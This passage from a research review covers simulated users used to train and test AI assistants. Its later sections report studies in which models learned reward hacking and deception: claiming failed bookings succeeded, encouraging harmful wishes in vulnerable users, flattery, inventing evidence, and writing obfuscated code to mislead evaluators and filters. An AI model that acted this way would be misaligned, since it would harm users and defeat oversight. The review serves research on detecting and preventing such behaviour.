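The difference between the dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so the comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest group of AAVE speakers had only 22 members. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for American speakers of Standard American English. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

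The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English, and 32.2% with the simulated customer. An assistant trained with this simulator would presumably get little training on the speech it misinterprets most often. Its average reward would not reveal the problem, because it would be calculated only from conversations with the simulated customer.

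The simulated customer asked questions in 18.8% of its turns, compared with 9.8% for people overall and 4.3% for Nigerian participants. An assistant trained with this simulated customer could learn to leave things unexplained until asked.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. Human customers were responsible for 62.2% of their failures, for example by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task, while simulated customers were responsible for 40% of theirs. Training with the simulator would thus give an assistant more practice in avoiding its own mistakes than in noticing the customer's.

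### Errors that simulators share

Using several simulated partners instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested this on survey answers, where good human data exist. He had six models from four families answer 60 opinion questions as residents of 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys.

Each model's error can be split into two parts:

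error of model s = b + dₛ,

where b is the average error of the six models and dₛ is how far model s departs from that average. Suppose that 40% of people agree with a statement, and that two models put the figure at 60% and 64%. Their shared error is 22 points, and each departs from it by only 2. The models agree closely and are both badly wrong.

Errors that the models shared made up 58% of the error variance. Averaging over more models cannot remove these errors, and they don't show up as disagreement between models. Larger models did little better, with the two largest making unacceptable errors in 63.2% of the estimates clear enough to judge, compared with 63.6% for the smaller ones. A speaker trained with a panel of such listeners could still learn to exploit the errors they share.

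About two-thirds of the shared part of the error was the same in every country. If the models overstate agreement by 20 points in both France and Japan, the estimated difference between the two countries is still correct. Zerhoudi notes that a constant bias would also cancel when comparing two systems with the same simulated user, though one has to test whether the bias is constant. Likewise, a listener that overrates every reply to a question by the same amount still ranks the replies correctly. However, the estimated differences between countries were still off by 16.6 points on average, compared with 19.9 for the estimates themselves, so comparing countries removes only some of the error.

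A small amount of human data can reduce simulators' consistent errors. Zerhoudi measured the average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 points. A developer might correct a simulated listener in the same way, by measuring how much more it trusts each kind of reply than a sample of people does. Whether this would work is unknown, because the experiment covered one-off survey answers. In a brief additional test on recorded conversations in which one person asked another for a donation, all the simulators overstated how willing people were to engage.

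### Being persuaded

Few studies have presented the same arguments to both people and models. Most of those studies are about opinions, which have no correct answers, so they don't directly show whether simulated partners accept corrections as people do.

The closest comparison is *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), which uses 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and mark the replies that changed their mind. Each pair answers the same post, but only one of the two replies changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

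The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Because half of the replies had succeeded with people, it equals

κ = (share of successful replies that the model accepts) − (share of unsuccessful replies that it accepts).

The eight models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 38% of the replies that had persuaded the poster and 27% of those that had not, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted 84% and 75% respectively. Both models barely distinguish the replies that persuade people from those that don't. They therefore rank replies poorly as well as accepting them at the wrong overall rate, and a median cut, which corrects only the rate, would not make either model a good substitute for a person.

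A low kappa does not measure only the difference between models and people, because a second person might also do badly at predicting what changed a stranger's mind, and posters may not have read every reply. But the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Replies that brought in material absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Assertive wording helped with people but had no clear effect on models. Chen and colleagues also found that models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. A model rewarded for persuading such a partner could learn to repeat the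 partner's own themes and mention credentials instead of raising points the partner had not considered.

Mentioning credentials might even make an argument less persuasive to people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and after every turn asked them how much they agreed. The more GPT-5 appealed to authority, the less people moved towards its position. With 32 participants, the result was only just statistically significant, but the same pattern appeared in 750 debates from an earlier study.

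The turn-by-turn records also show that about half of the participants hardly changed their minds, while the others changed a lot early in the conversation and then went partly back to their original views. A reward based on agreement at the end of a short conversation would miss any later reversal, so a model could learn to seek quick concessions that don't last.

Simulated people may also be too easy to persuade overall. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) compares how real and simulated participants responded to chatbot conversations meant to encourage environmentally friendly behavior. Simulated participants based on real people's profiles shifted about 7.5 points more than the real participants, and entirely invented ones shifted about 11.1 points more. A model trained to persuade simulated people could learn to use weak arguments because those are enough to persuade them.

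Moore and colleagues tried to build a better simulated target. Their program divides each message into separate claims, uses these to update a network of related beliefs, and then has a language model write a reply that fits the new beliefs. Its conversations scored 81.3 on a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to a person, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for a model that was only told to play the part. Giving that model a description of the belief network did not help, so the improvement seems to come from explicitly updating the beliefs.

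The scores came from another language model, GPT-5.4, and model judges have their own biases. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the real ones in 795 conversations. Simulators that a model judge rated realistic could still differ from people in vocabulary variety, and their scores changed when a different model judged them. A score slightly above that of real people therefore does not establish that the program changes its beliefs as people do.

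## How the choice of simulated partner changes what the model learns

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same assistant with different simulated users, kept everything else the same, and had people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, but not the one trained with an ordinary model playing the user.

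### One assistant, four partners

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. All four partners were versions of the larger Qwen2.5-14B:

- The plain role-player has a prompt telling it to act as a human user with a given aim and to avoid too much detail.
- A second role-player continues from a real user's opening message.
- A third has a randomly drawn persona in its prompt, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers.
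- The fine-tuned simulator learned to predict what real users wrote in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It also continues from real opening messages.

Each conversation has an aim, such as making a text more concise, which another model inferred from a real WildChat conversation. The simulated user sees the aim, but the assistant has to infer it from the messages. The conversation ends when the simulated user stops it or after five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Two open models, which also see the aim, then score the assistant from 0 to 10, and their average score is the reward. Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several conversations from the same starting point and makes the replies in the higher-scoring conversations more likely.

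Unlike LACIE's listener, which determines the reward directly, these partners affect training through their messages, each of which sets the situation the assistant has to handle next.

### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

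| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants often said that the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gave personal replies that were attentive to context. It tended to lose comparisons when participants wanted short or strictly formatted replies.

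The two training partners differed in their opening messages as well as in fine-tuning, since the plain role-player invented its own. The human study therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the real openings. Suh and colleagues also tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations, which allows a fairer comparison. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three commercial models that were not judges in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

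| Partner in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings account for some of the difference, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won 60.0% of its comparisons with the assistant trained with a role-player that had real openings. WildBench may somewhat favor the fine-tuned simulator, because the benchmark's tasks and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat. The human study did not have this problem.

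The advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. There was no significant difference in mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on these tasks depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, and less on how it deals with the user.

### Larger simulators

Using a larger role-player did not help significantly. Suh and colleagues gave the persona prompts to two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and the assistants trained with them met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the figures rose from 60.7% to 61.5% and 64.8%. Most of that gain came from the largest simulator, as the two smaller ones produced about equally good assistants. A larger model presumably learns more from users' messages when fine-tuned, whereas a better role-player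 may just write more fluently than users do.

These results also make it less likely that the main finding was due to chance. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant with each simulator, and their confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs. But all three assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators met more of the requirements than any of the five trained with role-players.

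### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator to check whether the assistants had merely adapted to their training partners. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, based on later WildChat conversations, that no assistant had trained with. The table gives the judges' average scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores are comparable only within a column, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others.

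| Partner in training | Tested with plain role-player | Tested with fine-tuned simulator | Tested with second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real openings | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

All the trained assistants look equally good when tested with the plain role-player, and their differences appear in the other two columns. A developer who tested only with the training partner would see a 20-point gain and conclude that the plain role-player was sufficient.

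Cross-simulator testing doesn't replace testing with people. The assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one even with simulators it hadn't trained with, yet people had no preference between the two. These scores apparently came from the judges used in training, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly. A cross-simulator test should change the judge as well as the partner.

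### Why predictable users teach less

Suh and colleagues attribute their results to the range of situations each partner creates. Role-players are more predictable than real users, so the assistant practises in a narrow range of conversations. It then handles confusing or frustrated messages badly, and its poor replies can lead to even less familiar situations.

The scores by turn support this. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained with a role-player that had real openings. In tests with the role-player, the gap between the two assistants stayed about the same as conversations went on. In tests with the fine-tuned simulator, both did worse in later turns, but the assistant trained with the role-player declined faster. There is also a precedent outside language models in earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, where a program coordinated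 well with people in a cooperative cooking game after training with a model that imitated human players.

The main finding may be weaker in other settings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* reports a similar comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and 4-billion-parameter simulators that continued conversations from real opening messages. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements. When an external judge provided the reward, training raised this to 39.8% with a role-player and 40.6% with a fine-tuned simulator. The 0.8-point difference is small compared with the 4.9 points in the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues. The reason is unclear because the simulators, assistants and reward methods all differed between the two studies.

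Both experiments used very small assistants and conversations in English, and both rewarded general helpfulness, not calibration or resistance to bad arguments. They therefore can't settle whether a realistic partner matters more for these skills than for general helpfulness. It may matter more because these skills depend on how people react, or less because training for them usually relies on questions with right answers.

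### Ways to build a partner, from cheap to expensive

Prompting a model to play the user needs no human data, but the model easily slips out of its role. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flipping the Dialogue* by having a simulated user ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant said it did not know and asked the user for the answer. As the user, GPT-4o stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in its role 80% of the time, so here too the better assistant was not the better user.

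Real opening messages take almost no effort to add if a developer has conversation logs. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, using them raised the share of requirements met by 3 points compared with the plain role-player. Personas require writing a varied set of descriptions, and the assistant trained with them gained about 1 point more. The two assistants were nearly tied when compared directly, with a win rate of 51.0%.

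Fine-tuning a simulator on human messages requires a large collection of real conversations. Naous and colleagues started with 384,336 from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise each user's aim in general terms, because the simulator could have copied its messages from a detailed summary. They then trained the model to predict the user's next message, rather than the assistant's, from the aim and the conversation so far. They also trained it to produce an end-of-conversation marker after the assistant's last reply. Training the 8-billion-parameter version took 227 hours on four GPUs.

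Naous and colleagues found that fine-tuning a user simulator worked better when they started from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant. The fine-tuned simulator stayed in its role 94% of the time. It was also much better at ending conversations where real users had ended them, which models role-playing as users rarely did.

GPT-4o scored 74.6% on mathematics and programming tasks when another GPT-4o simulated the user, and 57.4% when the fine-tuned simulator did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But the fine-tuned simulator conveyed 77% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for the GPT-4o simulator, and added its own demands in 44% of conversations, compared with 1%. These differences may have caused some of GPT-4o's failures. The experiment had no human users for comparison, so the lower score doesn't show that the fine-tuned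 simulator is more like a person.

**Training the simulator to pass for human** adds a stage of reinforcement learning. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a large judge model sees a real user's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one generated. It gives a score s from 1, when the real message seems more likely to be human, to 7, when the generated one does. The simulator's reward is

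(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

The cap at 5 stops the simulator from earning more by seeming much more human than the real user, which happened in early runs.

Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real user's message. For chatbot conversations, people chose the generated message 57% of the time after this training, compared with 49% after fine-tuning alone. For discussions on Reddit, an online forum, the figures were 50% and 41%. People who could not tell the simulator from real users would choose its messages 50% of the time, so fine-tuning alone had already reached that level for chatbot conversations. The 57% result suggests that the extra training made messages fit people's idea of a user better than real messages do. The reward allows this because a score of 5 earns more than a score of 4, the midpoint of the scale. Wang and colleagues leave the training of assistants with such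 a simulator to future work, so it is unknown whether the extra stage produces better assistants.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, add written criticism to the simulator's training. A judge explains what was unconvincing about a simulated reply, and the simulator uses that advice to write a better one. Training then makes the simulator more likely to write such replies without advice. On a test of user simulation derived from Naous and colleagues' work, ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the gain, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.47 to 0.86. With the written criticism, the score reached 0.93.

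A developer can also train the simulator to rate the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to add a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and other reactions to each user turn in WildChat. The simulator learned to produce these before writing its next message. In 909 conversations that real users had rated, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated at 0.38 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a role-player of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.38 for the simulator and 0.34 for the role-player.

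An assistant trained with these ratings as the reward met 41.4% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 41.1% when an external judge scored conversations with the same simulator. The main benefit was computational, since training took less than half the computation. For confidence training, a simulator could similarly estimate the probability that the answer is right. But a partner that also sets the reward gives the assistant a direct incentive to manipulate that partner.

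### Partners that leave things out

Since real users are harder to work with than role-players, a developer might make the simulated partner more difficult. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested one way of doing this by replacing randomly chosen sentences in a simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible" before the assistant saw them. The customer did not know that anything was missing. The table gives the success rates of Qwen3.5-4B on retail and booking tasks.

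| Replies in training | Retail: complete / 40% missing | Booking: complete / 40% missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% / 32.0% | 77.3% / 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% / 41.2% | 85.5% / 74.6% |
| 20% missing | 45.1% / 40.2% | 84.0% / 77.1% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% / 39.2% | 85.9% / 74.8% |

Training with incomplete replies did not reliably help the assistant handle them, and on the retail tasks it made the assistant worse with customers whose replies were complete. The small improvement on booking tasks is within the variation between runs, since three runs with the same settings differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or removing more sentences as training went on, did not reliably help either.

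The assistant had to recognise which gaps mattered, not just ask more often. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but success hardly changed. Bao and colleagues also took 150 conversations in which a needed detail seemed to be missing and continued each in several ways. Restoring the customer's words raised success by 11 points. Asking the customer once to repeat them recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 conversations whose labels passed a check. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

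Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question gets no more than a pointless search. Bao and colleagues had the assistant keep a hidden note of what the task required, what was missing and what it had tried. Their method then compares turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation. On booking tasks with 40% of sentences missing, this raised success from 74.8% to 81.5%. An assistant trained the same way on complete replies reached 80.8%, so for this model nearly all of the gain came from better credit assignment rather than from training on incomplete replies.

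This is compatible with the findings of Suh and colleagues, whose fine-tuned simulator differed from the role-players in what it wrote. Bao and colleagues' customer wrote the same cooperative messages as before, but the assistant received less of them. Real omissions also leave no marker where something is missing. So the result shows only that adding one kind of difficulty to an otherwise ideal customer is not enough.

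In a smaller experiment, Bao and colleagues trained one assistant with customers played by gpt-oss-20b and another with customers played by gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each assistant did better than the other when tested with the customer model it had trained with. After eight passes, each did worse than the other in the same test. Comparing assistants across simulators at a single point in training can therefore be misleading.

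### Partners that break their instructions

A simulated user can also spoil an interaction by ignoring its instructions. Jain and Sandhu had a judge model check whether seven simulators followed the instructions for 375 customer-service tasks. The judge found at least one violation in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, so the agent's success does not show that the simulator followed its instructions.

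The most common violation was giving information too early. One customer gave his name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. Violations of this kind changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. In training, the agent would get full reward without practising how to collect information. Violations in which the customer abandoned its goal were less common but lowered the success rate by 52 points, so training would penalise the agent for the customer's mistake.

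Price was a poor predictor of reliability. Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations at about 1.8 cents each, compared with 77.8% at 18 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 86.4% at 5.6 cents for Gemini-3.5-Flash. The judge found nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 telecom conversations in which a program detected that the customer had skipped a required action.

A simulated customer can break its instructions by volunteering its phone number and still behave like a person, since real customers do this too. Jain and Sandhu measured only instruction-following, and they did not train any agents. Their results are still useful for training because a simulated partner has to do what the exercise requires, however human it sounds.

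### Choosing a listener for confidence training

None of these experiments compared partners for confidence training, so the procedure below is an extrapolation from their findings and from the earlier evidence on how people and models react to confident wording.

1. **Collect people's reactions to replies.** Show people a few hundred replies that vary in subject, wording and correctness, and ask how likely each is to be right. Chat logs are a poor substitute because they seldom reveal whether the user believed the answer. Gemini classified 85% of the WildChat user turns it labelled as neutral, with neither criticism nor praise.
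2. **Compare several listeners with these reactions.** Include cheap role-players from different model families and, if there are enough data, a listener fine-tuned on some of the human judgements. If training only ranks replies, choose the listener whose order within each subject is closest to people's. If training uses a proper scoring rule, the listener's probabilities have to match as well.
3. **Check that the listener follows its instructions.** Replace right answers with wrong ones while leaving the wording unchanged. If the listener is supposed to judge only the wording, its probability should stay the same.
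4. **Train a speaker with each of the best two or three listeners.** Repeat the runs if possible, because differences of a few points may be chance.
5. **Test every speaker with listeners it has not met.** One of them should come from another model family, since about half of LACIE's gain in AUROC disappeared with a different listener. Prefer the training listener whose speaker does best in these tests, even if another speaker scores higher with its own listener.

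### Choosing a partner for persuadability training

This procedure is also an extrapolation. It assumes questions with an answer key, as in persuasion-balanced training.

1. **Start from real disagreements.** Gemini labelled 33,776 user turns in WildChat as criticism of the assistant's reply. A developer could select those about checkable facts and let the simulated partner continue from there. Suh and colleagues suggest continuing for only a few turns from real conversations, because a fine-tuned simulator becomes less reliable as the conversation moves away from its training data.
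2. **Use two kinds of partner.** A fine-tuned simulator can supply the short, vague or stubborn objections that people make. In Naous and colleagues' tests, theirs kept to its original aim 95% of the time when the assistant suggested something else, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. A role-player is probably better for arguing from a document, since Suh and colleagues expect their fine-tuned simulator to struggle with long instructions.
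3. **Make each kind of partner right equally often.** Suppose that the role-player is right in 80% of its disputes and the fine-tuned simulator in 20%. The model could then make the correct choice 80% of the time by yielding to polished messages and resisting untidy ones. It would learn to distrust people who write badly.
4. **Check that each partner does its part.** It should defend the assigned answer, quote the document accurately and not reveal that somebody told it to argue. Remove conversations in which it gives up without a reason, because the model would get credit for persuading a partner that was not really arguing.
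5. **Add incomplete arguments only if they help.** Compare the result with a model trained on complete arguments, and test both models on both kinds. Bao and colleagues' findings give little reason to expect an improvement from missing information alone.
6. **Test with a new partner and a new judge of the conversation, if there is one.** Measure how often the model keeps right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones after each turn. A model that copes with the first objection may still give in to the third, and the difference between Suh and colleagues' assistants grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on.

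## Checking the trained model for exploitation and testing it with people

A model exploits its simulated partner when it learns to produce whatever the partner rates highly, whether or not a person would benefit. The model can learn this without planning to, because some replies happen to contain a trick that raises the partner's rating, and training makes those replies more common. Suppose 1% of a model's replies mention an invented credential, and the partner scores those replies 3 points higher than the rest. By the formula for ideal RLHF training, their share rises to 17% with β = 1 and to 80% with β = 2.

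Exploitation can also appear late. Shapira and colleagues point out that a trait may become rarer under weak training and more common under strong training, because a few very high rewards count for more as the training strength β grows. Suppose that half of the replies flatter the user and half correct a mistake. Each correction earns 1 point, while 90% of the flattering replies earn 0 and the other 10% earn 3. The share of flattering replies then falls to 45% at β = 0.5 but rises to 52% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 2, so a developer who checked only early in training would conclude that flattery was declining.

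An answer key limits what a model can exploit, but only in the part of the reply the key covers. LACIE's key, for example, does not prevent the speaker from inventing a backstory for a right answer.

### Signs of exploitation

A developer can look for exploitation by comparing measurements that should improve together. A gap between them may be a sign of exploitation, though it can have other causes.

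| What rises in training | What should rise too | Innocent reason for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the training partner | Reward from partners of other model families | The other partners are harder to satisfy |
| Share of answers accepted | Share of answers that are right | The model was too hesitant before |
| Approval straight after the conversation | Approval once the user knows the outcome | A sensible choice turned out badly |
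| Average reward | Benefit to each group of users | Small groups give noisy averages |

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained with a plain role-player scored far higher than the untrained assistant when paired with that role-player, but people did not prefer it to the untrained one. Kenton and colleagues found that reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

If acceptance rises while accuracy stays flat, the developer should measure acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. A formerly hesitant model that has learned to convey how reliable each answer is gets more of its right answers accepted, while one that has learned to persuade also gets more of its wrong answers accepted.

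### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the approval of simulated users, with no answer key. Another copy of the same model played most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini played the rest. The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains a model on single replies marked good or bad instead of on pairs of replies. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and learned from the users' reactions.

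| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice: the user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that led to a pleasant experience | To leave out the risks |
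| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and rarely behaved this way at first, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful replies still emerged within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed similarly.

Because Williams and colleagues prompted the simulated users to reward these replies, the experiment cannot show how many real people would do so. A more worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to target them even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

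Random checks can easily miss this. Even if every conversation with the 2% is harmful, a sample of 30 conversations has a 55% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also missed it, because the targeted model scored about the same on them as the original.

Two countermeasures had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and more often discouraged the user from making the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. Such a filter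 is a second simulated judge, which a model can also learn to exploit.

Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

A model can target particular users only if it has clues about who will judge it. LACIE's speaker has none, because it always faces the same listener and sees only the question, so any trick it learns has to work on that listener in general. Training with several partners reduces the reward for a trick that works on only one of them, but if the partners write in recognisable styles, the model can learn a different trick for each. Developers should report results for each partner as well as the average.

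### Feedback after the outcome

A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) postpones the rating until the simulated user has seen the outcome. A language model simulates that outcome without relying on what the assistant said. The assistant can still influence the user's choice, but it can't make a bad choice look good afterwards.

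Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots. In one example, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the details of each option. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't specify the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome recommended C.

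True utility, the measure of real benefit, is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. Buying C therefore scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, simulated the outcomes, and compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training preferences. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, trained with DPO or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

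| Training | When the customer gives feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | after the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | after the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet their average utility was so low that at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable. They would have done better to buy nothing. Liang and colleagues call the immediate version RLHF, but its feedback also came from the simulated customer, so the comparison is about the timing of feedback, not whether a person or a model gives it.

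The effects extended beyond shopping. On HaluEval's question-answering test, which measures how well a model recognises invented information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training on feedback given after the outcome.

### Testing hindsight feedback with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person had one assigned requirement and used one chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and the study used returns to measure regret.

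| Chatbot's training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a survey at the end of the chat would have missed a large difference in how well the chatbots served people. That difference is good evidence that a benefit learned from simulated customers can transfer to real ones. However, participants did not use the untrained model, so the study cannot show whether immediate feedback made the chatbot worse for people or just failed to improve it. Participants also chose from a few set questions and received replies prepared in advance.

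In a separate check of the simulated customer, 30 people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten. With only ten scenarios, however, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement extends down to about 69%. The majority votes also don't show how many individuals disagreed.

Hindsight works best when the consequences appear soon and are easy to simulate. A shop has a list of product features, which is close to an answer key, whereas nobody can look up how a change of career will turn out. Liang and colleagues give a bound on the error from looking only N steps ahead. When comparing two models, the difference in estimated benefit is off by at most

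γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of possible rewards per step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total benefit can vary by 10 points. The possible error is 3.1 points after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A short simulation can thus miss harm that comes late.

### When people are misled

People's approval is also an imperfect standard. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two models of 7 billion parameters and had people judge their answers from before and after training. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages.

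Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements. Arrows in the table go from the result before training to the result after it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
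| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, readers ended up less accurate than chance. Reduced effort does not explain the decline, since readers used the full three minutes both times and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

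The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which was harder to read. The students therefore relied on a few tests of their own, and incorrect programs often passed all of them.

The programming experiment used a kind of simulated evaluator. Wen and colleagues found in a pilot study that people judged programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's judgements almost as well as one person's judgements did with another's (0.59 compared with 0.63), but training on it still produced programs that misled people.

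A partner that reacts like a person prevents only the tricks that people would see through. A trick that exploits a weakness people share with the partner will work on them too, and only an answer key or a real outcome can expose it. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

A deception detector adapted by Wen and colleagues also failed. The method, which examines a model's internal activations, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the team's own programming model.

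### LACIE's test with human listeners

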